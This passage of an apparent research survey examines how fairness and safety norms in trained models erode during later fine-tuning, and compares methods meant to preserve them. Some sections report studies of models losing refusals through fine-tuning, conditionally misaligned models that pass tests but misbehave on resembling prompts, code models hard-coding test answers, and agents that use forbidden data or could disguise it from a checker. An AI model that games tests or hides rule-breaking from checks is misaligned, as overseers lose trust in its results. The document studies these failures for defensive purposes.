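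The researchers then gave the model a new output layer and fine-tuned the whole model without the penalty. In the simplest version, they split posts from the social network Gab into two halves and used one half for each stage, so both stages had the same kind of data.

| Use of the fairness penalty | Gap on Gab posts | Gap on template sentences | Harmless news sentences left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
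| In neither half | 37.4 | 17.7 | 75.4% |
| In the first half only | 34.3 | 10.0 | 81.4% |
| Trained on the second half only, with the penalty | 18.7 | 4.8 | 84.1% |

The gaps compare how often the detector wrongly flags posts about particular groups with how often it wrongly flags posts in general. On the template sentences, the penalty in the first half still lowered the gap by 7.7 after fine-tuning, compared with 12.9 for a penalty applied at the end. By this rough measure, about 60% of the improvement remained. The same calculation gives 70% for the news sentences and only 17% for the Gab posts, where the difference from the unpenalised model is within the variation between runs.

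Full fine-tuning therefore removed much more of the norm than training a new output layer did in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, although the models and penalties differ too much for a direct comparison. Changed data can't explain why the norm weakened, but the cause could be a mixture of forgetting and pressure to ignore the norm for better accuracy. Ignoring the norm did improve accuracy when Jin and colleagues trained on the whole Gab corpus. The penalty lowered the detector's F1 score, a common measure of accuracy for rare outcomes, from 49.6 to 43.4. On half of the corpus, the penalty made no measurable difference to F1, so the pressure may have been weaker in the split experiment.

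Jin and colleagues also tracked the gradient during fine-tuning. At the end of penalised training, the gradients of the classification loss and the penalty cancel, as they do at the constrained optimum in the regression. If both gradients are small, the classification loss pushes the model only weakly once the penalty is removed. The importance of the group words and its gradient both stayed low throughout fine-tuning. They suggest that a norm survives better if the first stage of training finds a solution where accuracy and fairness barely conflict.

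In experiments that moved a detector from one dataset to another, freezing the representation did not reliably help compared with full fine-tuning. When the detector moved from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, to Gab, freezing lowered the gap on template sentences from 12.2 to 7.8. When it moved from Gab to Stormfront, freezing raised the gap from 6.9 to 8.2 and cut the share of harmless news sentences left unflagged from 81% to 65%. For a third detector, meant to avoid flagging African American English as toxic, freezing cut the share of harmless tweets left unflagged from 81% to 65%.

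A possible reason is that the penalty in the two hate speech cases limited the detector's use of group words without removing them from the representation. Freezing would then preserve that information, and the new output layer could use it. This doesn't explain the third case, where the researchers had trained the representation to hide dialect from an opposing classifier. Another explanation, from Jin and colleagues, is that a frozen model has less flexibility to learn the new task, so it relies more on simple but misleading clues. In the third case, the detector's accuracy on its own task also fell from 91% to 83%, which fits their explanation.

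Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, are more pessimistic about reducing bias before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the language model BERT to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, they either added random noise to the model's word representations or replaced its pretrained parameters with random ones. Neither change had much effect on the final bias. Across occupations, the final bias depended more on the share of women's biographies in the fine-tuning data than on the bias measured before fine-tuning.

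But neither change taught BERT a fairness norm. Random noise doesn't teach a model to ignore sex, and a model with random parameters hasn't learned anything. The experiments therefore show that fine-tuning data can produce bias from several starting points, but not how long a learned norm lasts during fine-tuning.

These studies show how easily a model finds proxies. After Baksi and colleagues had removed the pronouns from the biographies, giving each occupation equal numbers of men and women did not change the bias. It fell only when they also removed the 75 words most closely associated with "he" and "she". Removing words was less effective for toxic comments. A pretrained BERT could still classify the single word "gay" as toxic when the word was missing from the fine-tuning data, presumably because it had learned the association from the web. Earlier training therefore mattered in that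 case, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

### When the data change

To test the third kind of later training, researchers would have to retrain a fair model on new data while keeping its fairness term. The next two studies, both of changing data, each isolate part of this test, but neither is exactly this test.

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used American census surveys from 2014 to train models to predict who earned more than $50,000, then tested them without retraining on data from each year up to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, while violations of both demographic parity and equal opportunity stayed almost constant, for ordinary models and for models with three different fairness corrections.

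The result for demographic parity is not very surprising, because a fixed model's approval rates depend only on its inputs. The rates stay the same if each group's ages, jobs and education do. If more people with a given job and education start to earn over $50,000, the model becomes less accurate but its parity gap doesn't change. Equal opportunity also depends on who actually earns that much, so its stability is stronger evidence.

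When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and tested it in another, the effects were much less predictable than when they tested it on data from later years. Both accuracy and fairness could improve or worsen, and a model that satisfied demographic parity in the state where it was trained often violated it in another. They leave open why changing the state did more damage than changing the year, but the population may have changed less over four years than it differed between states.

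Das, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Fake It*, studied retraining on new data, but without a fairness term at any stage. Their models detected deepfakes, which are fabricated or altered images of people. Forgers keep inventing new methods, so the researchers trained each detector on 11 datasets in the order they appeared. After every stage, they checked whether the detector caught fakes equally well for people of different ages, sexes and skin tones.

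After training on the first dataset, the detector had an equal-opportunity gap between skin tones of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A detector then trained only on each new dataset in turn ended with a gap of 0.206 on the original test images. Another detector, trained at every stage on all the data so far, ended with a gap of 0.003. The final gaps between men and women were 0.089 and 0.001, respectively.

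Both detectors were rewarded for accuracy, so that reward alone can't explain the difference. The first detector no longer had the old data. Its average accuracy on the methods it had seen fell to 46.6% after the fifth dataset, while the detector with all the data stayed close to 99%. At the start, the first detector probably had almost no gap between groups because it caught nearly every fake, whoever was in the picture. As it forgot how to recognise the old fakes, it made more mistakes on some groups than on others. Nobody had taught the detector a fairness norm, so this is forgetting rather than erosion in the strict sense.

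Maintaining accuracy didn't prevent this. Das and colleagues also tried six methods that help a model remember earlier datasets. The best of them, SOYO, ended with an average accuracy of 93%, but its gap in accuracy between skin tones on the first dataset was 0.547, compared with 0.414 for the detector that used none of these methods. Groups with little training data did not always fare worst, so collecting more balanced data might not solve the problem.

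Some apparent losses of fairness come from the way researchers measure it, and a model that appears to lose its fairness on new data may never have been fair outside its training set. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) audited models on public data about credit, health, criminal justice and other subjects, using a common correction that sets a different cut-off score for each group. In the health data, one model's demographic parity gap rose from 0.089 to 0.253 after the correction. That model had almost memorised its training records, and the cut-offs came from the same records. When Narla chose the cut-offs on separate records instead, the gap fell from 0.086 to 0.037.

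Small groups cause a similar problem. The test set for the reoffending score COMPAS contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model's equalized-odds gap was 1.000, the worst possible value, but 0.296 when the smallest groups were excluded. A few different defendants in the next year's data could change such a figure a lot, even if the model stayed the same.

Narla also tested a monitor that raises an alarm when a gap stays above 0.1. It flagged nine of 21 corrected models almost immediately, because the correction had never brought their gaps below that limit. Someone who first checked those models a year later could easily think the correction had worn off, when they had never met the limit. Narla simulated the later changes in this audit by moving the gap 60% of the way back to its original size. The simulations test the monitor but provide no evidence about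 how quickly a working credit or clinical model becomes less fair.

### Accuracy pressure or changed data?

The studies by Jin and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from further training without the penalty and how much comes from changing the forum. On template sentences, about 60% of the improvement survived when both stages of training used Gab posts. When the detector moved between forums, 18% survived from Stormfront to Gab and 31% from Gab to Stormfront. Taken at face value, these figures imply that further training removed about 40% of the improvement and changing the forum removed another 30 to 40%.

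These percentages are uncertain. From Stormfront to Gab, the remaining improvement was smaller than the variation between runs, and the forums differ in more than their language. The 40% also includes forgetting and the effect of a new output layer, so it is better treated as an upper estimate of the effect of the pressure towards accuracy. Still, this pressure seems unlikely to have caused most of the loss when the data also changed. The deepfake results support this, since the equal-opportunity gap hardly grew as long as the detector kept its old data.

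The balance could be different for a norm that strongly limits accuracy. Before removing the fairness constraint, none of these experiments measured how much loosening it slightly would improve accuracy, so we can't check whether the norms that limited accuracy most also eroded fastest.

What most of this work lacks is a control in which the fair model trains further on *unchanged* data without its fairness term. If the gap widens there too, new data can't be the reason. A full experiment would start from one fair model and train four copies for the same number of steps:

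| | Fairness term kept | Fairness term dropped |
|---|---|---|
| More data of the original kind | Effect of further training alone | Adds the effect of dropping the term |
| New data | Adds the effect of changed data | Combines both changes |

The split of the Gab posts comes closest to the upper right cell, but Jin and colleagues compared it with models that had different histories, not with a matched copy that kept the penalty. With all four copies, researchers could also see whether dropping the penalty does more damage on new data than on old. It would if the forbidden information had become more useful, as when the coefficient of $x_2$ rose in the regression.

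## Which methods make a norm hold

An engineer who expects training to push a model toward breaking a norm can counteract that pressure, remove any gain from breaking the norm, or leave the model unchanged and enforce the norm outside it. Most of these methods work while someone applies them, but they differ in how much accuracy they sacrifice and in what happens when the model passes to someone who doesn't apply them.

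### Penalties that adjust themselves

In the regression with one forbidden input, a fixed penalty of 0.4 kept the weight on $x_2$ at zero until new data raised the shadow price to 0.512. The weight then climbed to 0.175. An *adaptive multiplier* would have prevented this, because its strength depends on how far the model is from obeying. After every training step, or every few, it changes by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \kappa\,C(\theta)\big),$$

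where $C$ measures the violation and $\kappa$ is a step size. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises as long as $C$ is above zero and falls when $C$ is below it.

Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0.4, the old penalty, and the model trains to its optimum between updates. The best weight on $x_2$ is then $(0.512 - \lambda)/0.64$. With $\kappa$ at 0.1, the first update adds 0.0175 to $\lambda$, and each update closes about 16% of the remaining gap between $\lambda$ and 0.512. The weight drops from 0.175 to 0.032 after ten updates and to 0.006 after twenty. Nobody has to estimate the shadow price in advance, and if it falls the following year, $\lambda$ falls too.

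Ramirez and colleagues tested an adaptive multiplier on the classifier whose average predicted probability had to reach 70%. None of their 20 fixed penalties had hit that target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 hit it, and the five smallest failed only because the multiplier grew too slowly before training ended. The method added about 5% to the running time on this task and under 2% on a larger one, where the constraint limited how many of a network's parameters could be active. Searching for a fixed penalty usually takes longer. In one example with a limit on active parameters, the search took seven full training runs.

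The multiplier can also overshoot and oscillate. On the problem of minimising $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le 0.5$, the plain update never settles, because no fixed $\lambda$ makes the solution at $\pi/6$ a minimum of the weighted sum, not even a local one. Ramirez and colleagues damp the updates, which they describe as equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty alongside the multiplier:

$$\cos x + \lambda\,(\sin x - 0.5) + \frac{c}{2}\,(\sin x - 0.5)^2.$$

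At $\pi/6$, with $\lambda$ at its correct value of 0.58, the second derivative of this sum is $0.75c - 1.15$. When $c$ is above about 1.54, the solution is a local minimum and training can stay there. The quadratic penalty alone would leave a small violation, which the multiplier removes, but this adds one more number to tune.

An adaptive multiplier enforces only what $C$ measures, on the data used to measure it. A model that meets the constraint on its training data may fail it on new customers. In the regression, $C$ is only the weight on $x_2$, so the weight on $x_1$ can still rise. On the new data it rises from 1.3 to 1.48, so the proxy carries more of the forbidden information than before, even though the model fully meets the constraint on $C$.

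### Removing the part of a step that breaks the norm

*Gradient projection* needs no penalty strength. Let $g$ be the gradient of the task's loss and $n$ the gradient of a loss that measures departures from the norm. If $g \cdot n$ is negative, the next step on the task would increase the violation. The method then replaces $g$ with

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot n}{\|n\|^2}\,n,$$

which has no component along $n$. In the regression, when the new data arrive, $g$ is $(-0.18, -0.62)$ and $n$ is $(0, 1)$. Projection leaves $(-0.18, 0)$, so the weight on $x_1$ starts to rise and the weight on $x_2$ stays where it is.

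*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies projection to language models whose fine-tuning data contain harmful examples. The main experiment fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful requests with harmful answers and the rest were short texts to classify by sentiment. The norm loss was the KL divergence from the original model's answers to 100 harmful requests. On average, the model gave unsafe answers to 49.4% of test requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% with projection. With projection, the rate hardly changed as the share of harmful data grew. Accuracy on the sentiment task was 94.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 93.7% with projection.

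It is harder to tell how much of this comes from projection, because the method also adds $n$ itself to every step, which pulls the model back towards its old answers. The choice of norm loss mattered a great deal when there were few examples. With ten, a version that copied written refusals left 31.5% of answers unsafe, compared with 4.6% for the KL version. The test requests also came from the same collection as the examples that defined the norm, so the result is weak evidence about other types of harmful requests. The full method used nearly four times as much computing (memory multiplied by time) as ordinary fine-tuning. A lighter version used about twice as much and left 11.7% of answers unsafe, in a setting where ordinary fine-tuning left 54.1%.

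The curvature theory suggests an objection: training can start in a harmless direction and later turn towards damaging the norm. In the earlier two-parameter example, the task's loss is $-a - ab$ and the damage to the norm is $\tfrac{1}{2}kb^2$. Both parameters start at zero, where $n$ is also zero, so there is no conflict to remove. A method that checked for conflict only at the start would let $b$ climb to 0.47 in ten steps of size 0.1.

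Yi and colleagues recompute both gradients at every step, which answers most of the objection. In the example with $k = 1$, $b$ reaches 0.01 on the second step. At the third step the gradients conflict, projection removes the conflict, and $b$ stops rising. But the example has exact gradients and only one sensitive direction. A real system estimates $n$ from a small batch and removes one direction at a time. If a norm is sensitive to changes in a hundred directions, a large step can do some damage along the other ninety-nine before the next gradient reflects it.

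Projection may also have little effect when the data are harmless. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict, and found that it was −0.16 when every example was harmful, −0.05 when a quarter were, and 0.02 when none were. Yet Guo and colleagues found that a hundred harmless examples could eliminate a model's refusals. If the average gradients don't conflict in such a case, a method that acts only when gradients conflict would rarely intervene, and any protection would have to come from the added pull towards the old answers.

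All of this assumes that whoever trains the model can measure whether it follows the norm. An insurer that doesn't record customers' sex can't compute a penalty for using it. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two parties. A compliance officer holds data on the sensitive attribute and trains a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) that helps a shared model predict it. The officer gives the developer the adapter but not the data. The developer then trains a separate adapter for the task, with a penalty meant to keep its changes to the model unrelated to those made by the officer's adapter.

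This consistently reduced bias on photographs of faces, while accuracy and related measures held steady or improved. Training the two adapters against each other helped only in some cases. Subtracting the officer's adapter from the model before training on the task, to make the model forget the attribute, had no clear benefit, as one would expect if the photographs still show the attribute and the task still rewards relearning it.

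### Penalties on a few words

A KL penalty on everything a model writes slows the loss of the norm, but it also slows learning of the new task. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply the penalty to only about 50 tokens. They ran harmful requests through a model before and after it was trained to refuse, and picked the tokens whose probability rose most. The list starts with "I", "'m", a comma, "or" and "Such", and includes "cannot".

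These tokens affect refusals. When the researchers raised the tokens' scores in the model without safety training, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. When they blocked the tokens, the share rose to 41.5%. Doing the same to random tokens changed little.

During fine-tuning, the penalty keeps the probabilities of these tokens close to their values in the original model, with more weight on the tokens that had changed most. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The last two columns show how often harmful requests from one test collection succeeded.

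| Task | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy with the penalty | Harmful successes, ordinary | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 81.7% | 80.9% | 94.5% | 29.5% |
| Sentiment | 95.9% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 20.5% |
| News topics | 89.9% | 89.1% | 95.0% | 13.5% |

The paper's title credits the choice of tokens, but its own breakdown on the news task points elsewhere. A penalty on the whole vocabulary left 73% of harmful requests succeeding, and restricting it to the chosen tokens lowered this only to 69%. Weighting the tokens brought it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came when the researchers changed what the model had to match. A reference model that reads a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer becomes less inclined to refuse, so they blended in its predictions from the answer alone, without the request. (A last adjustment, which recovered some accuracy,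 put the figure back up to 13.5%.)

The penalty has the same weakness as any other penalty of fixed strength. Wang and colleagues found that the scores of the chosen tokens still declined gradually over five rounds of training, though far more slowly than without the penalty. When the news data contained nothing harmful, ordinary fine-tuning barely affected refusals, so the penalty lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for very little benefit.

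It also suits only norms that show up in particular words, such as refusals, which begin in a few standard ways. An insurance quote that depends on the customer's sex looks like any other quote. The model that recalled more Enron addresses after training on facts had seldom refused even before that training.

### Mixing in examples of the norm

The simplest way to oppose the pressure is to add examples of good conduct to the later training data, but this works poorly in the regression. Suppose 10% of the training examples show the predictions of the best obedient model and the rest show real outcomes. The best weights for the mixture are a weighted average of the two solutions, so the weight on $x_2$ falls only from 0.5 to 0.45. Even when half of the examples show the obedient model's predictions, the weight is still 0.25.

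A language model can refuse one sort of request and comply with another, so mixing norm examples into the training data works much better when the model can tell them from the rest. Yi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to a customer's 1,000 examples. The share of unsafe answers was 3.1% when 5% of the customer's data were harmful, and 37.5% when 25% were. At 25%, the harmful examples outnumbered the safety examples by more than two to one, and the two sets taught opposite answers to similar requests.

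The ability to separate cases can also let bad behaviour survive training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models that had learned to misbehave broadly from narrowly harmful data. Mixing harmless examples into those data, or training on examples of good conduct afterwards, made the models pass standard tests. But they still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful data in some way. The added examples had taught the models to behave well in most contexts but left the old behaviour in place in others.

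### Withholding the data

If nothing in the data reveals the forbidden information, a model can't use it to become more accurate, so training creates no pressure to break the rule. In a small example from Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment, no model produced the invented email addresses, which had never been in the training data.

Withholding information works this well only when the remaining data contains no proxies for it. If every address had followed a guessable pattern, a model could have worked them out from the names, and withholding the addresses would have protected nobody. In the regression, $x_1$ recovers 36% of the accuracy lost by deleting $x_2$, and further inputs can recover most of the rest.

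Deletion also has to happen before a language model memorises the record. Removing a memorised record from the next dataset still leaves it in the model's parameters, and later training may make it easier to recall.

### Estimating with the forbidden input, then averaging it out

If the forbidden input is deleted before training, the model learns to use its proxies instead. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes training the model with the forbidden input included, so that each permitted input's weight reflects only its own contribution to the prediction. Then, for each prediction, the engineer replaces the forbidden input with its average. In the regression, training gives $x_1$ a weight of 1 and $x_2$ a weight of 0.5, and $x_2$ averages zero, so the prediction is $x_1$.

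| What the engineer does | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Extra mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both inputs | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Deletes $x_2$ | 1.3 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Estimates with $x_2$, then averages it out | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Deletes $x_1$ as well, because it is a proxy | 0 | 0 | 1.85 |

Removing the proxy effect raises the extra error from 0.16, the level with deletion alone, to 0.25. Banning the suspicious input $x_1$ adds far more error because it also discards the legitimate part of $x_1$. Pope and Sydnor compare their method with such bans, which lose much more accuracy.

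This is the method behind the €112 premium in the earlier example, and behind the benchmark that Aseervatham and colleagues used for German premiums.

The method requires the insurer to collect the information that the norm forbids it to use, which many EU insurers would prefer not to do. It also requires accurate records. If the recorded $x_2$ contains random error with a variance of 0.64, the weight on $x_1$ is 1.15, and half of the proxy effect remains after averaging. This matters for attributes that companies can only guess, such as race inferred from a surname and an address.

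The method doesn't equalise results either. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated, the prediction is still 0.6 higher on average when $x_2$ is one unit higher. This difference is acceptable if the norm only forbids using $x_2$, because the difference comes from what $x_1$ legitimately predicts. A norm that requires equal average predictions would need a stronger method. Anyone who thinks that a norm can govern the estimate itself would consider the method a plain violation, since the model computes a man's risk and a woman's risk before it averages them.

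### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

*Inoculation prompting* applies a similar idea to language models. The training data contain both wanted and unwanted behaviour. Engineers add an instruction to each training prompt telling the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, train as usual, and leave the instruction out when people use the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to answer in capitals but still answered in English.

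Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so there is less pressure to change the model as a whole. If a model answers in Spanish with probability $p$, a training example in Spanish pushes up the log-odds of Spanish in proportion to $1 - p$. If $p$ is 1% without the instruction and 95% with it, the instruction reduces $1 - p$ from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction accounts for the Spanish in the training data so that the rest of the model doesn't have to, just as $x_2$ accounts for its share of the data in the regression when the engineer leaves it in during training.

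Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a case close to forbidden information. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned the ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. The test data had the opposite pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. In the best case, telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance score higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false clue. Instructions that named something other than ambiance, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

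They also trained a small model entirely on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. With two of their four inoculating instructions, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It seems to have learned format and syntax from the bad examples without learning to cheat. Using the instructions on clean data did not significantly harm performance on the main tasks, though in one setting the model became worse at following instructions in general.

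Engineers have to know which behaviour to inoculate against, and small changes in the instruction's wording can matter a lot. In a test on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked, but telling it to "respond as if" the solution was correct worked much less well. Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no instruction drew out the behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often fail to draw out the behaviour, possibly because the model refuses them. Early experiments by Wichers and colleagues also suggest that protection weakens with longer training, once the model no longer interprets the instruction as it did at first.

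The most serious limit is that a prompt can bring the unwanted behaviour back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad medical, financial, legal, security and sports advice, with an instruction that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. With no instruction at test time, the 7-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 1.2% of the time. When the researchers put the training instruction back, the rate rose to 48.1%.

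Some of that may be obedience, since the instruction asks for malice. But prompts that only mentioned risky advice or unusual tips also raised the rate of harmful answers, and Kwon and colleagues report that in one case from Tan's experiments, "You write secure code" brought the misconduct back. The best predictor of a prompt's effect was how closely the model's internal activity resembled its activity during the inoculated training. In the 7-billion-parameter models, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of harmful answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity of wording. Engineers could use it to search for dangerous prompts, although a correlation doesn't show that the internal state causes the behaviour.

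An inoculated model may ignore the forbidden clue by default and still be able to use it. In the restaurant experiment, when prompted to rely on ambiance, the inoculated model did so more than the ordinary one. If an insurer inoculated a model against using applicants' sex, any application form that mentions sex could lead the model to use it.

### Checking where the inputs came from

A norm can also hold because something outside the model enforces it. Bao and colleagues, whose AI agents chose hospital data that wouldn't exist at admission, built a program to catch this. Every column in the original data is labeled as available or unavailable at the moment of prediction. An input to the model passes only if it lists the columns it came from and all of them are available. The program drops the inputs that fail and refits the model.

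The check traces where each input came from, so renaming an input doesn't hide its origin. When the researchers renamed length of stay as a "severity index", a filter that looked for suspicious names went from catching the leak in all ten runs to catching it in none, while the origin check still caught it every time. The origin check also made no mistakes on 90 test cases that included misleading names and inputs built from several columns.

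In the August 2026 runs with an explicit rule, a warning that a program would check for leaks cut DeepSeek V3's violations from nine in ten runs to five, and GPT-4o's from four to none. When the agents received the program's findings and could revise their choices, neither agent's final model contained a forbidden input. But the agents' revisions were unnecessary on this task, because dropping the flagged inputs and refitting the model removed the leak just as well.

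Most of the accuracy given up could not have been achieved in real use. On the artificial hospital data, removing the forbidden inputs lowered one model's precision-recall score, which depends heavily on how many flagged patients really die, from 0.45 to 0.27. A doctor using the model at admission could never have got the higher score. One repaired model scored 0.269, about the same as a model the researchers had built by hand to follow the rule (0.261).

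The program doesn't verify the list, so an agent would pass if it falsely declared a harmless origin for a forbidden input, or if its own code mixed later information into a permitted column. Clinical experts also haven't yet confirmed the labels for the real hospital data. If the agent's reward depends on the score *before* the check, the agent has an incentive to disguise forbidden inputs, because a successful disguise would raise its reward. Scoring only the refitted model removes that incentive for every leak the program can detect.

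This kind of check suits leakage norms well, because whether data is available at prediction time can be checked column by column. It would be much less useful against proxies for sex, because a column with an innocent origin, such as a postcode, can still reveal other things about a person.

### Correcting who sees housing adverts

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, enforces a norm on the results of its advertising system. In June 2022 it settled a US Justice Department case accusing it of breaking the Fair Housing Act, partly through the algorithms that decide which users see a housing advert. Even if an advertiser chooses a broad audience, a system that predicts who will respond can show the advert mostly to one sex or one racial group. The settlement required Meta to build a system that reduces such imbalances.

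Once enough people have seen an advert, Meta's Variance Reduction System compares their mix of sexes and estimated racial groups with the mix in the eligible audience. If the two differ, the system changes how strongly the advert competes for the next viewers, then measures again. This works much like an adaptive multiplier, but it adjusts each advert's delivery rather than the prediction model's parameters. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so the system relies on group-level estimates based on surnames and places of residence, and errors in those estimates limit what it can correct.

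The targets, which the Justice Department announced in January 2023, allowed a difference of up to 10% between the two mixes. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep 91.7% of the covered housing adverts within this limit for sex and 81.0% for estimated race. The consultancy Guidehouse was to verify Meta's figures. The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, the settlement no longer obliges Meta to meet the targets.

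A target for the mix of viewers doesn't set how many people see an advert. If men see it twice as often as women, the system can close the gap equally well by showing it to more women or to fewer men. The target also doesn't limit how much advertisers lose when the system meets it by passing over people who were more likely to respond, and a compliance figure doesn't measure that loss.

### When somebody else retrains the model

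A multiplier or a projection is part of the training procedure, and nothing in the trained model prevents later training from undoing its effect. If somebody continues training the regression on the new data without the multiplier or projection, the weight on $x_2$ immediately starts to rise, at a rate set by the full shadow price of 0.512.

The model with the averaged-out input does even worse. Once the constraint is removed, the best obedient model regains a weight of 0.21 on $x_2$ by $t = 1$ on the original data. The averaged model regains 0.28 because it lost more accuracy under the constraint and has more to recover. If the new owner has no data on $x_2$, 63% of the proxy effect returns by $t = 1$ instead.

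Deletion works as long as nobody who retrains the model has the deleted data or a new proxy for it. Checks outside the model survive any amount of retraining, unless the person who retrains it can also remove them. For norms that exist only in the parameters, the best hope is earlier training that makes them harder to remove. Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits, for example, slowed later damage but didn't stop it.

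| Method | Effect on the pressure | Accuracy given up | Survives retraining by someone who doesn't apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive multiplier | Rises to match it | The cost of the norm (0.16 in the regression) | No |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each step that opposes the norm | 0.6 points on a sentiment task | No |
| Penalty on selected tokens | Opposes it with fixed strength | 0.8 to 3.1 points on three tasks | No |
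| Norm examples mixed in | Opposes it more as their share grows | About 0.1 points on a sentiment task | No, if the new data reward violations |
| Withholding the data | Removes the direct gain, but not the gain from proxies | 0.16 in the regression | Yes, if the new owner lacks the data and better proxies |
| Estimating, then averaging out | Removes the proxies' gain during training | 0.25 in the regression | No |
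| Inoculation prompting | Weakens the push to change default behaviour | Little in most tests | No, if the new data show the behaviour |
| Origin check on inputs | Blocks the forbidden inputs it detects | None that was available at admission | Yes, if every new model must pass it |
| Meta's delivery system | Leaves it in place and corrects the result | Not covered by the targets | Yes, while the system stays on |
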